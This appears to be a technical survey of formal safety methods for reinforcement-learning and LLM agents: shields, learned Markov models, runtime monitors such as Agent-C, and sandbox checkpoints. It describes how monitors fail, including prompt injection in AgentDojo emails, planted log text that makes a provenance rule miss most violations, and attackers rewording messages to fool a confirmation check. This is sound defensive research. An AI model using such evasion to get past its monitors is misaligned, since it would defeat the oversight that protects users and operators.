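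### How small errors add up

Suppose that in every state, the learned model's prediction of the next state is off by at most ε. This means that no set of possible next states has a predicted probability that is wrong by more than ε, a measure known as total variation distance. Now run the real system and the model side by side from the same state. It is possible to draw their next states jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε, and the same holds at every later step for as long as they have agreed. After H steps, they have agreed throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and in that case either both have entered lava or neither has. Therefore

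|true risk − predicted risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

With ε = 0.01, the predicted risk is off by at most 0.1 over ten steps. Over 200 steps the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't be off by more than 1.

A small error in a model can in fact lead to a large error in predicted risk over many steps. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor where each step carries a 1% chance of falling through a hidden trapdoor. A model that leaves out the trapdoors predicts no risk over any number of steps, but the true risk is 9.6% over ten steps and 87% over 200.

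To keep the total error at 0.1, the error per step has to shrink as the horizon grows, and the amount of data grows with the square of the horizon. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) observations. At 95% confidence, for an action with two possible outcomes, this gives:

| Horizon | Allowed error per step | Observations per probability |
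|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 50 steps | 0.002 | about 461,000 |
| 200 steps | 0.0005 | about 7.4 million |
| 318 steps (an average run on *OSWorld 2.0*) | 0.0003 | about 18.7 million |

If a model has a million such probabilities and all the estimates must be right at once, even the ten-step horizon takes about 87,500 observations of each, or 88 billion altogether.

Watching whole runs and counting how many go wrong avoids the dependence on the number of states. For a system of any size, 18,445 independent runs are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.01. But this gives only the risk for one agent from one starting point.

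The bound also requires the error to be small in every state, while training usually makes it small only on average. A model with an average error of 0.01 could be completely wrong in states that make up 1% of its data. Dangerous states are often rare in the data, so they are likely to be modelled badly.

### Shields built during training

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) gave their agents no model at the start. The agents had to cross slippery grids without falling into pits. The 24 grids came in three layouts, each in eight sizes. An agent explored for 1,000 episodes, then a program learned an MDP from the recorded runs and computed a shield. This cycle repeated 30 times.

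The program arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges two points in the tree if statistical tests find no difference in what happens after them. Merging creates loops, so the learned model also covers runs that nobody has recorded. People chose the abstraction that the program receives, which contains only the terrain of the current square and the directions of any neighbouring pits, not the agent's coordinates.

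Shielding made hardly any difference on the small grids or in the layout where the pits were far from the best route. It helped on the larger grids of the other two layouts. On the largest "walls" grid, all the shielded agents learned to reach the goal consistently within about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded ones still weren't doing so after 30,000.

These shields looked only two steps ahead, and the agents had to fall into some pits before the program could learn about them. Tappler and colleagues point out that the learned MDP approaches the true one only with unlimited data, so no finite number of runs gives a guarantee.

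*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) assumes more prior knowledge. The designer must know which transitions are possible, and the program learns only their probabilities. It updates its estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The paper's five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states.

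They compared this learned shield with one computed from the true probabilities. In most environments, the two shields led to about the same number of violations during training. The main drawback of the learned shield was lower reward. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged in. After training, agents with the learned shield earned 8.3 on average, and about 4% of their episodes were unsafe. With the true-model shield, agents earned 19.9 on average, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. For agents trained without a shield, 99% of episodes were unsafe.

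More caution did not always make the agent safer. For each probability, the default shield keeps a range of plausible values and assumes the worst one. The range is narrower for states the agent has visited many times, so those states look safer than unfamiliar ones that may be better. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, this kept the agent on a mediocre route it already knew.

A pessimistic shield treats untried actions much like dangerous ones, so it can prevent the learning that would correct it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent make a random move 5% of the time, without consulting the shield. This helped the agent find better routes in some environments, but the shield does not cover every action during training. Their default method for estimating the ranges also has no guarantee for finite data. One of the alternatives does, but it needs more data, and its ranges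 sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

A shield may need a long horizon to detect a danger at all. In a "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a shield horizon of 75 steps or fewer, agents took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. But the Hε bound becomes useless at long horizons unless the model is extremely accurate.

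### Imagined futures in Atari games

The most accurate model of an Atari game is the emulator that runs it. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an earlier method, bounded prescience shielding, that used the emulator to look up to five steps ahead. The method has no model error, and it reduced violations of several rules where the danger was only a few steps away. In the worst case, though, it has to try every sequence of moves. With the 18 actions an Atari joystick allows, that is about 1.9 million sequences for five steps, which makes the method too slow to use during training.

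Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the emulator with DreamerV3. This is a world model, a neural network that compresses screen images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They added a part that predicts violations of the safety rule. The shield works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
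2. The world model generates 512 possible futures that begin with this action and continue for 15 steps under the agent's own policy.
3. Two further networks estimate the danger beyond that point, which extends the horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
4. If at least 99% of the futures are free of violations, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise a backup policy, trained in the same world model to avoid violations, chooses a different one.

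Nobody has to write down how the game works, but someone still has to label its states as safe or unsafe, so the method needs a formal rule just as an ordinary shield does.

The table shows violations over 10 million steps of training, in a single run per game.

| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With the shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
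| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

These are large reductions, and in three games the shielded agent also reached a much higher best score. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. But one run per game is weak evidence. In Enduro, an older unshielded algorithm, Rainbow, also had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

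Seaquest also allows a comparison with a hand-written model. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, which used one, prevented every oxygen violation but did not protect against enemies. The learned shield covers more of the game because its rule also forbids being hit by enemies, but its agent still broke that rule about once every 250 steps. Some of those violations were unavoidable because the world model starts out untrained.

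### What the theorem requires

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a PAC guarantee for their method. Let n be the horizon and e the acceptable error in the estimated risk. If the world model's prediction is off by at most e/n in every state, then (2/e²) · ln(2/δ) imagined futures are enough to estimate the risk to within e, with confidence 1 − δ.

The Atari experiments set e to 0.09, so 512 futures give a confidence of only about 75%. With a horizon of 30 steps, the world model's error would have to be at most 0.003 in every state. The experiments measured violations and scores but did not test whether DreamerV3 is that accurate.

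The requirement should be twice as strict. The proof allots half of e to sampling and half to the world model, and limits the world model's contribution to n/2 times the error per step. The trapdoor corridor is a counterexample. Its error of 0.01 per step produces a difference of nearly 0.1 over ten steps, above the proof's limit of 0.05. The proof goes wrong by comparing where the two systems are on average over the n steps. An agent that falls through a trapdoor halfway along has spent only half its time at the bottom, so this average understates the chance of having fallen by the end. Requiring an error of at most e/(2n) per step repairs the theorem.

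The version for continuous environments already has the stricter requirement. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) measures the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions, and requires that error to be at most e²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, this keeps the total variation distance within e/(2n).

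The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot sees only camera images and must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The baseline is a version of DreamerV3 that is penalised for violations but has no shield. Both columns for the shielded agent show the simplest of three variants, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Violations, penalty only | Violations, shielded | Reward, penalty only | Reward, shielded |
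|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

The shield more than halved violations in two of the tasks but also reduced reward. The unmodified Atari method had given erratic results here, probably because the agent kept heading for the goal through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking. All three variants therefore also penalise the agent for unsafe behaviour. In a longer run of 10 million frames, only the simplest variant appeared to become unstable.

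### Learned models that a model checker can read

A world model has too many internal states to list, so Goodall and Belardinelli sample futures instead of running a model checker. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2022) trains a network to compress a continuous environment into a finite MDP that a model checker can handle. The paper proves bounds on how far this MDP is from being bisimilar to the environment, and estimates the quantities in those bounds from samples to get a PAC guarantee.

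This addresses a weakness of the world-model theorem, because one can measure whether the condition holds. However, the measurement is an average over the states that a particular policy visits. If the average error is 0.001, the model could still be completely wrong about a state that comes up once in a thousand steps. A retrained agent may visit different states, so the measurement has to be repeated after retraining.

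### Markov chains fitted to LLM agents

For LLM agents, researchers have mostly learned models of the agent and its environment together. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), later renamed ProbGuard, collects records of an agent's runs and reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another to build a Markov chain whose probabilities reflect the agent's decisions. At each step of a new run, the system looks up the current state and computes the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe one. If that chance exceeds a threshold, the system stops the agent, asks the user, or tells the agent to reconsider.

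In one example, a household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The chain has five states, one for each combination of "fork inside" and "microwave on" and one for the end of the task. From the starting state, the estimated chance of reaching the unsafe state is 4%. Once the fork is in the microwave, the estimate rises to 34%, so a guard with a 5% threshold intervenes before the robot turns the microwave on.

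The experiments with simulated household tasks gave these results. A run can count as both unsafe and completed.

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop when the risk exceeds 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop when the risk exceeds 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Reconsider when the risk exceeds 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

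According to the paper's abstract, the system enforced safety on up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks and maintained up to 80.4% task completion. These figures come from different settings, and both are relative to the unguarded agent. In the setting that prevented 93.6% of unsafe runs, the guarded agent completed about one task in ten. With a threshold of 50%, the chain did worse than the simple rules on both safety and task completion.

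The driving results look better than they are. With a threshold of 30%, the system predicted every violation in seven scenarios, up to 39 seconds ahead. But the scenarios were chosen because they lead to violations, so an alarm that was always on would also have predicted all of them. The alarm in the collision scenario comes close to this, because the chain's three states for ordinary driving have estimated collision risks of 42%, 47% and 57%, all above the threshold. One of these is the state where the car is nearly stationary and nothing with priority is ahead. With a threshold of 70%, the system missed the violations in six of the seven scenarios. The tests also used Apollo, a conventional self-driving platform, so they provide little evidence about LLM agents.

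Wang and colleagues give a PAC rule for when to stop collecting data. In their ten-state example, with an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the rule requires about 1,087 observed transitions for one state. The fork example has 184 transitions out of its starting state. With that many, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.1 for each probability at 95% confidence. Sharper methods would roughly halve that margin, but it would still be large compared with a threshold of 5%.

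The chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, but an LLM agent also acts on its instructions. More data would not remove the resulting error. Suppose that when the fork is in the microwave, a robot told to heat lunch goes on to turn the microwave on 90% of the time, and a robot told to tidy up does so 2% of the time. If 36% of the recorded robots were heating lunch, the chain gives every robot a risk of 34%. That is the correct average, but it is far too low for the robots heating lunch and far too high for those tidying up. Adding the task to the state would fix this case, but it would require more states and more data, and the number of possible instructions is unlimited.

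The PAC guarantee also covers only the prediction. Once the guard prompts an agent to reconsider, the agent's behaviour no longer matches the records. In the experiment, 14.1% of runs still became unsafe when the guard intervened at a predicted risk of 10%.

A related proposal, *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), keeps learning while the agent runs. It converts the agent's inputs and outputs into events, uses them to update an MDP, and repeatedly checks that MDP with a probabilistic model checker. This lets the model follow changes in the agent's behaviour. But after a change, the earlier observations no longer describe the agent's current behaviour, and the system has to collect thousands of new ones before a tight bound holds again.

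### A guardrail trained on consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does not use an explicit model. It borrows the idea of a state's safety value from control theory. This value measures how close the system will ever come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid it, and a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If the exact values were known, a guardrail could let the agent act freely until it chose an action that would make the value negative, and then substitute the best available alternative. This is the same logic as the deletion procedure on the lava grid.

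Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model with one billion parameters to estimate these values from text descriptions. It learned by trial and error in a simulator. Its estimates are approximate, so the evidence for them comes from tests.

In the driving task, a car must pass obstacles, and the guardrail answers multiple-choice questions about steering. The car's state consists of three numbers, two coordinates and a heading.

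| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Similar guardrail with access to the exact coordinates | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The trained guardrail does well for a system that reads only text, but it is less reliable as a monitor. It had rated as safe 44% of the actions from which it could not recover.

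In a second task, an agent must bring a shopping cart under a budget of $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. The guardrail succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Eight carts are too few to conclude much, since a method with a true success rate of 50% would succeed on at least seven about 4% of the time. The task also doesn't need a learned model, because the total is the sum of the prices. A short program that removes the five most expensive items succeeds whenever success is possible.

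The third task is closer to what makes LLM agents hard to model. The guardrail gives spoken-style advice to another language model, which plays a simulated driver and may ignore the advice. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who listened only to urgent warnings. In these tests, the guardrail received the correct steering action and only had to phrase it persuasively.

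Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, which many agent tasks lack. The method also has to be retrained for each new rule.

### What survives a change

These methods differ most in how changes after data collection affect their guarantees. The table assumes that the safety rule stays the same.

| Method | States in the learned model | What the guarantee covers | New agent | New task | New environment |
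|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues, with PAC ranges | 202 to 2,000 | all probability ranges are right, with 90% confidence | holds | holds | lost |
| World-model shield | too many to list | estimated risk, if the world model is accurate in every state | recheck accuracy | recheck accuracy | lost |
| Delgrange and colleagues | finite, learned | average error over the states one policy visits | lost | lost | lost |
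| Pro2Guard | 5 in the published examples | predicted risk, if the chain's assumptions hold | lost | lost | lost |

The table omits Tappler and colleagues' shields and Pandya and colleagues' guardrail because neither has such a guarantee. In tests on the driving task, the guardrail worked with three different language models without retraining. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the guardrail would work with other models.

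The first row holds up best because its model describes only the environment and leaves the agent's choices open, so the same model applies whichever agent makes them. A Markov chain fitted to an LLM agent includes those choices, which change with the user's request, the system prompt and the language model. Some coding sessions switch language models partway through.

It would therefore be better to learn only the environment, but for an agent with a browser, that means learning how websites and people respond to anything it might type. The experiments with PAC ranges started from a complete list of possible transitions, which nobody has for websites and people. Data can't supply that list either, because a transition that has never appeared in 10,000 independent tries could still have a probability as high as 0.03%, which could add up to a 9% risk over 318 steps.

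Learning is more practical when a hand-written model lacks only a few numbers. The refund agent in the earlier example has 32 states and known rules, but its shield depends on a language model to recognise when a customer has confirmed a refund. A shop could feasibly check 18,445 messages from customers who had not confirmed anything and estimate the rate of false confirmations to within 0.01. The estimate would cover any agent that used the same component to read confirmations. But it would apply only to customers who write like those in the sample, so it would not guarantee anything about an attacker who tries different wordings until one works.

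## What has been formally checked on LLM agents so far?

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for studies that specify, verify or enforce safety rules for LLM agents, and included 38. Existing systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies shows model checking on tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, which took 48 to 98 tool calls on average in Fan and colleagues' runs.

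These figures are rougher than they look. The review's cost table cites a single case study for the range of 5 to 30. One person screened the records, and six of the 38 entries are surveys or foundational papers that verify nothing. In September, three of the review's authors screened the results of a repeat search and agreed on 32 of 37 records. But they found ten relevant studies that the first search had missed, including AgentGuard, and unanimously rejected three studies that the review had included.

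Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. They rated it "moderate" for two claims and "very low" for seven. A "very low" rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two moderate claims, neither of which concerns a guarantee, are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually get the syntax right when they translate rules into temporal logic.

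Ratings like these suit measurements better than proofs. If a program provably blocks every call that breaks a rule, further experiments won't change that. The low ratings seem fair for claims about how often the agent still finishes its task, because that has to be measured.

### Model checking a language model's choices

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies ordinary probabilistic model checking to language models. The tool starts from a hand-written MDP. It describes the current state in a prompt, asks the language model for a move, and adds only the states that move can lead to, repeating this until no new states remain. Because the language model has chosen one move per state, the result is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the exact risk. The tool queries the language model live, but the environment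 exists only as a formal model.

The experiments covered five small open models on three tasks and produced Markov chains with between 4 and 691 states. The largest chain came from a simplified stock market task, on which a different model reached the five-hour time limit. On a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of the five models had a 96% to 98% chance of falling into the water, compared with 18% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

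The fifth model, Mistral, had no risk and only four reachable states. On that map, the only way to get both results is to answer "up" on every square of the top row. Mistral therefore slid back and forth along the edge forever, so it was provably safe but never reached the goal.

The tool needs an answer from the language model for every reachable state. On a laptop processor, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took over four hours to cover the lake's 17 states.

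A more serious restriction is that the language model must be memoryless. It gets only the current state, and a fixed random seed makes it give the same answer whenever that state recurs. An LLM agent's choices also depend on its earlier actions and their results. If the models on the lake were also given their past moves, each history would be a separate state. A move can have three outcomes, so ten moves could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. The result also holds only for one wording of the prompt, so any change to the instructions requires a new check.

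### Checking a workflow before it runs

Some developers restrict an agent to a fixed workflow. The workflow is a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human approval, and whose edges are the permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts these graphs from programs written with four popular agent frameworks and checks them before the agent runs.

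Agentproof checks whether an agent can send an email without approval, for example, by removing all the approval steps and searching for a path that still reaches the email tool. It checks rules about the order of events by pairing each node with the state of a small automaton and exploring every pair the agent could reach.

Agentproof checked synthetic graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. That time covers only structural checks, such as looking for steps with no way out. The 18 workflows meant to resemble real ones had 5 to 12 nodes. Xavier and colleagues wrote them and deliberately included some defects. The tool found structural defects in five of these workflows and flagged ten for having no human approval step, although some of those ten arguably don't need one.

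Agentproof's check is fast because it doesn't analyze what the language model writes. For the same reason, it covers very little of what an agent does when it chooses its own steps. For example, a coding agent's graph might have four nodes: start, language model, command line and end. The agent alternates between the language model and the command line until the model decides to stop. This graph has no dead ends, and it satisfies the rule "never call the tool *delete database*" because it contains no such tool. The agent can still delete the database from the command line. More generally, a plan that the agent makes while running is not in the graph, so Agentproof cannot check it.

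### Following a single run

A runtime monitor can handle such plans because it follows only the current run. For example, the rule "log in before reading customer data" becomes an automaton with three states: not logged in, logged in, and violated. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor looks up the state the call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is "violated". A run of 318 calls takes 318 lookups, regardless of how much storage the agent can access.

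Adding rules also takes little compute. The monitor keeps one current state per rule, so twenty rules of this kind need twenty lookups per call, and it never has to list their 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combined states. Xavier and colleagues, whose tool includes a monitor, measured about 247,000 events per second with five rules. Rules about data need more memory. To check "never refund the same order twice", the monitor has to keep a list of refunded orders, but only those from the current run.

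AgentSpec, a 2025 system, lets developers write rules that combine a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking a call. Each check takes milliseconds, and Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. VeriGuard, a Google system, generates a policy as program code, verifies it before the agent runs, and then uses it as a monitor. The proof covers only the policy, which has to be fixed in advance, and doesn't restrict what the agent plans.

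### Replacing a forbidden call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, go a step further with a system called Agent-C, which intervenes while the language model is generating its next tool call. In an online shop, one of its rules is that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C enforces such rules as follows:

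1. It keeps a log of every tool call, with its inputs and outputs, and can query the shop's database.
2. When the language model has written a new call, Agent-C adds it to the log. A solver then determines whether any continuation of the log could satisfy all the rules.
3. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. With open-weight models it can rewind to the start of the call. Commercial services don't give enough access for that, so Agent-C prompts the model again.
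4. After a set number of failures, it records an error message for the language model instead. The forbidden call never runs.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C live on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. In the table, "conforming" is the share of runs that broke no rule, and "success" is the share that broke no rule and completed the task.

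| Tasks | Model | Conforming, no guard | Success, no guard | Conforming, Agent-C | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 100% | 53.3% |
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Shop | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 100% | 73.6% |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 100% | 43.5% |
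| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 100% | 42.8% |

The design guarantees the 100%, so that figure mainly confirms that the code works. The success figures are more informative. They improved most for Qwen3-32B, which had the most to gain because it broke the rules in most of its unguarded runs. But a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure, so the table doesn't show whether agents completed more tasks overall with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C obeyed every rule in the airline tasks but still failed more than half of them.

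Agent-C made a bigger difference when the simulated customer was trying to get something forbidden. In 17 such shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request 29% of the time without a guard and 0% of the time with Agent-C.

The guarantee depends on what the log records. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that logs it. The solver can check that the log contains a confirmation, but the language model still determines whether the customer gave one, as with the refund agent.

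### Replaying recorded runs

Testing a monitor on recorded runs takes fewer resources than running an agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this with two security benchmarks, without running any agent. They used five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data to an outsider.

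In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4o. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one, and the rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 recorded chains. Three existing monitoring programs flagged the same chains, so a bug in the monitor is unlikely to explain the result.

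However, the rules flagged 29.3% of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about one in 40 flagged runs would be one. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

Most of the false alarms come from gaps in the logs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so every payment looks unapproved. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs. A simple list of risky tools would have done as well. Temporal logic can only help if the logs contain the events the rules refer to.

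The log also has to be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues tried a more specific rule that checks where a value in a tool call came from. Text planted in the history made a simple version of the rule miss at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version, which accepts a value only from the lookup that produced it, withstood the same attack.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call. A live monitor could have intervened in time in these cases, but a recording can't show what the agent would have done after that.

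### What a monitor cannot foresee

Because a monitor follows a single run, it can't detect whether a safe way to finish the task remains. Suppose an airline allows one change per ticket, and a customer wants a later flight and a business-class seat. The agent changes the flight, which breaks no rule. It then tries to change the seat, and the monitor blocks the call. The agent now has no permitted way to finish, although a single call with both changes would have worked.

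Nothing unsafe has happened here, and the agent can stop. This is common in office tasks, where an agent that hasn't started anything can usually refuse at the last moment, unlike a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake early. If the rule only forbids a second change, even a shield with a perfect model would have allowed the first one. To catch the mistake, the shield would need both a model of the booking system and a rule that includes the customer's goal, like the rules in Carr and colleagues' grids.

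Stopping an agent can violate a rule that requires it to do something later. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines precisely what a monitor can conclude mid-run. Its system compiles each rule into an automaton that can block a live agent's calls or score recorded runs, and the paper tests both uses.

If the rule is "answer every refund request", an unanswered request leaves the rule unmet but not yet permanently broken, because an answer may still come. The monitor therefore lets the run continue and reports a failure only if the session ends without an answer. It can block a forbidden action, but blocking can't make the agent take a required one.

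Agent-C's solver looks ahead, but only at what the rules allow. If the agent must close every file it opens, the solver lets it open one because a later call could close the file. The solver has no model of the tools, so it would do this even if the closing tool were broken. If the agent then tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The theorem that a completed run obeys all the rules covers only sessions that end normally.

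### Most unsafe actions blocked, few tasks safely completed

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking an agent's actions affects whole tasks. Two open-weight models were run live on the same τ-bench tasks, for 2,970 runs in total. In the most protected version, a checker compares each proposed action with the written policy and sends rejected actions back to the agent with an explanation. With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the checker blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings, under 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly.

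It is tempting to conclude that the blocking ruined the tasks. Dantas and colleagues include the claim that enforcement reduces safe success among the nine they rated. Sah and colleagues' own results don't support it:

| Model and tasks | Safe and correct, no checker | Safe and correct, with checker | Correct but unsafe, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
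| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a checker, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings. The clearest drawback was that agents with the checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In a separate test in the shop, safe success stayed near zero even when the limit was raised to 80 turns, so running out of turns was not the main problem.

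The 94.1% is also less impressive over a whole run. If the checker misses 5.9% of bad actions and an agent attempts 15 of them, there is a 60% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent. That is still too low to explain why about 97% of GPT-OSS-20B's completed shop tasks contained a violation, since the model had only 15 turns per task. The checker must have consistently overlooked some kinds of violation that the later audit counted.

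Sah and colleagues' design differs most from Agent-C in its checker, which is the same language model that acts as the agent and judges actions from text. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway, although this happened in only 28 runs. Agent-C checks exact rules against a log and a database, and never lets a forbidden call through.

Kamath and colleagues compared several guards on the same tasks with the same agent model, which helps to separate these differences. These are their results for Qwen3-8B in the shop:

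| Guard | Conforming | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 69.2% | 7.2% |
| AgentSpec, exact rules that reject a call | 85.8% | 29.4% |
| Agent-C, prompting again after a rejection | 100% | 36.5% |
| Agent-C, rewinding to the start of the call | 100% | 42.1% |

Safe success was rarer with the language-model judge than with no guard. Like the judge, AgentSpec only rejected calls and returned an error message, but it more than doubled safe success. This suggests that much of Agent-C's advantage comes from checking exact rules, and that generating a replacement call adds to it. The airline results are less clear, because AgentSpec slightly outperformed Agent-C there with Qwen3-32B (38.7% success against 35.8%). Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and someone who knew AgentSpec better might have written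 stricter ones.

The success rates from the two studies are not directly comparable. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model, and the two groups counted violations differently. They also used different agents, so the guards can't account for the whole gap.

Both studies used agents with a few narrow tools and a database that a program could query. This setup makes exact rules practical, but as with the refund agent, those rules would no longer be enough if the agent also had a command line.

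## Can the software around the model be verified instead?

The proof about the thousand files did not involve the language model. It worked because only three tools could access the files, and it failed once the agent got a command line. One remedy is to put the whole agent, including the command line, in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only exit is a checkpoint. The checkpoint compares every outgoing request with a written policy. One then has to prove what the checkpoint can let through, rather than predict what the model will do.

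### Why the model drops out of the proof

The checkpoint carries out a request only if the policy allows it. If a program can prove that the policy never allows a certain kind of request, such as one to delete the customer database, then no such request will take effect. This holds whether the model works correctly, makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of possible contexts, 10^5,000,000. It covers each request separately, so it holds at any horizon, whether the agent makes ten calls or a million. It also holds if a different language model takes over mid-session.

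Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checkpoint of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor. This is feasible because a model cannot affect the outside world directly, since another program has to carry out its tool calls.

The assumptions are now about software. Every route out of the sandbox must pass the checkpoint, the checkpoint must apply the policy correctly, and each tool must do only what its description says. If a tool called "read invoice" also deletes the invoice, an agent that calls it can delete an invoice without violating the policy.

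OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, addresses the first of these assumptions. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor program outside the agent's workload checks its outgoing requests, and can let the agent read from a web service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys and adds them to a request only after the request passes the check, so a script that the agent downloads never holds the credentials.

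### One query, as the solver sees it

When an agent on a long task needs a permission it lacks, someone has to decide whether to extend the policy. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies formal methods to such changes in OpenShell, drawing on earlier proofs about access policies at AWS. The basic question is whether the new policy allows any request that the old one forbade.

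People can easily get this wrong, as an example from AWS shows. A shop's agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless they contain limited-edition products. An administrator changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 units. This loosens the policy, because orders of 50 to 200 units that contain limited-edition products now qualify for the discount, but it looks like tightening because it adds a condition.

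Let q be the number of units, and let L be true if the order contains a limited-edition product. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two policies are:

old(q, L) = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new(q, L) = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The query asks for values of q and L that make this formula true:

new(q, L) ∧ ¬old(q, L)

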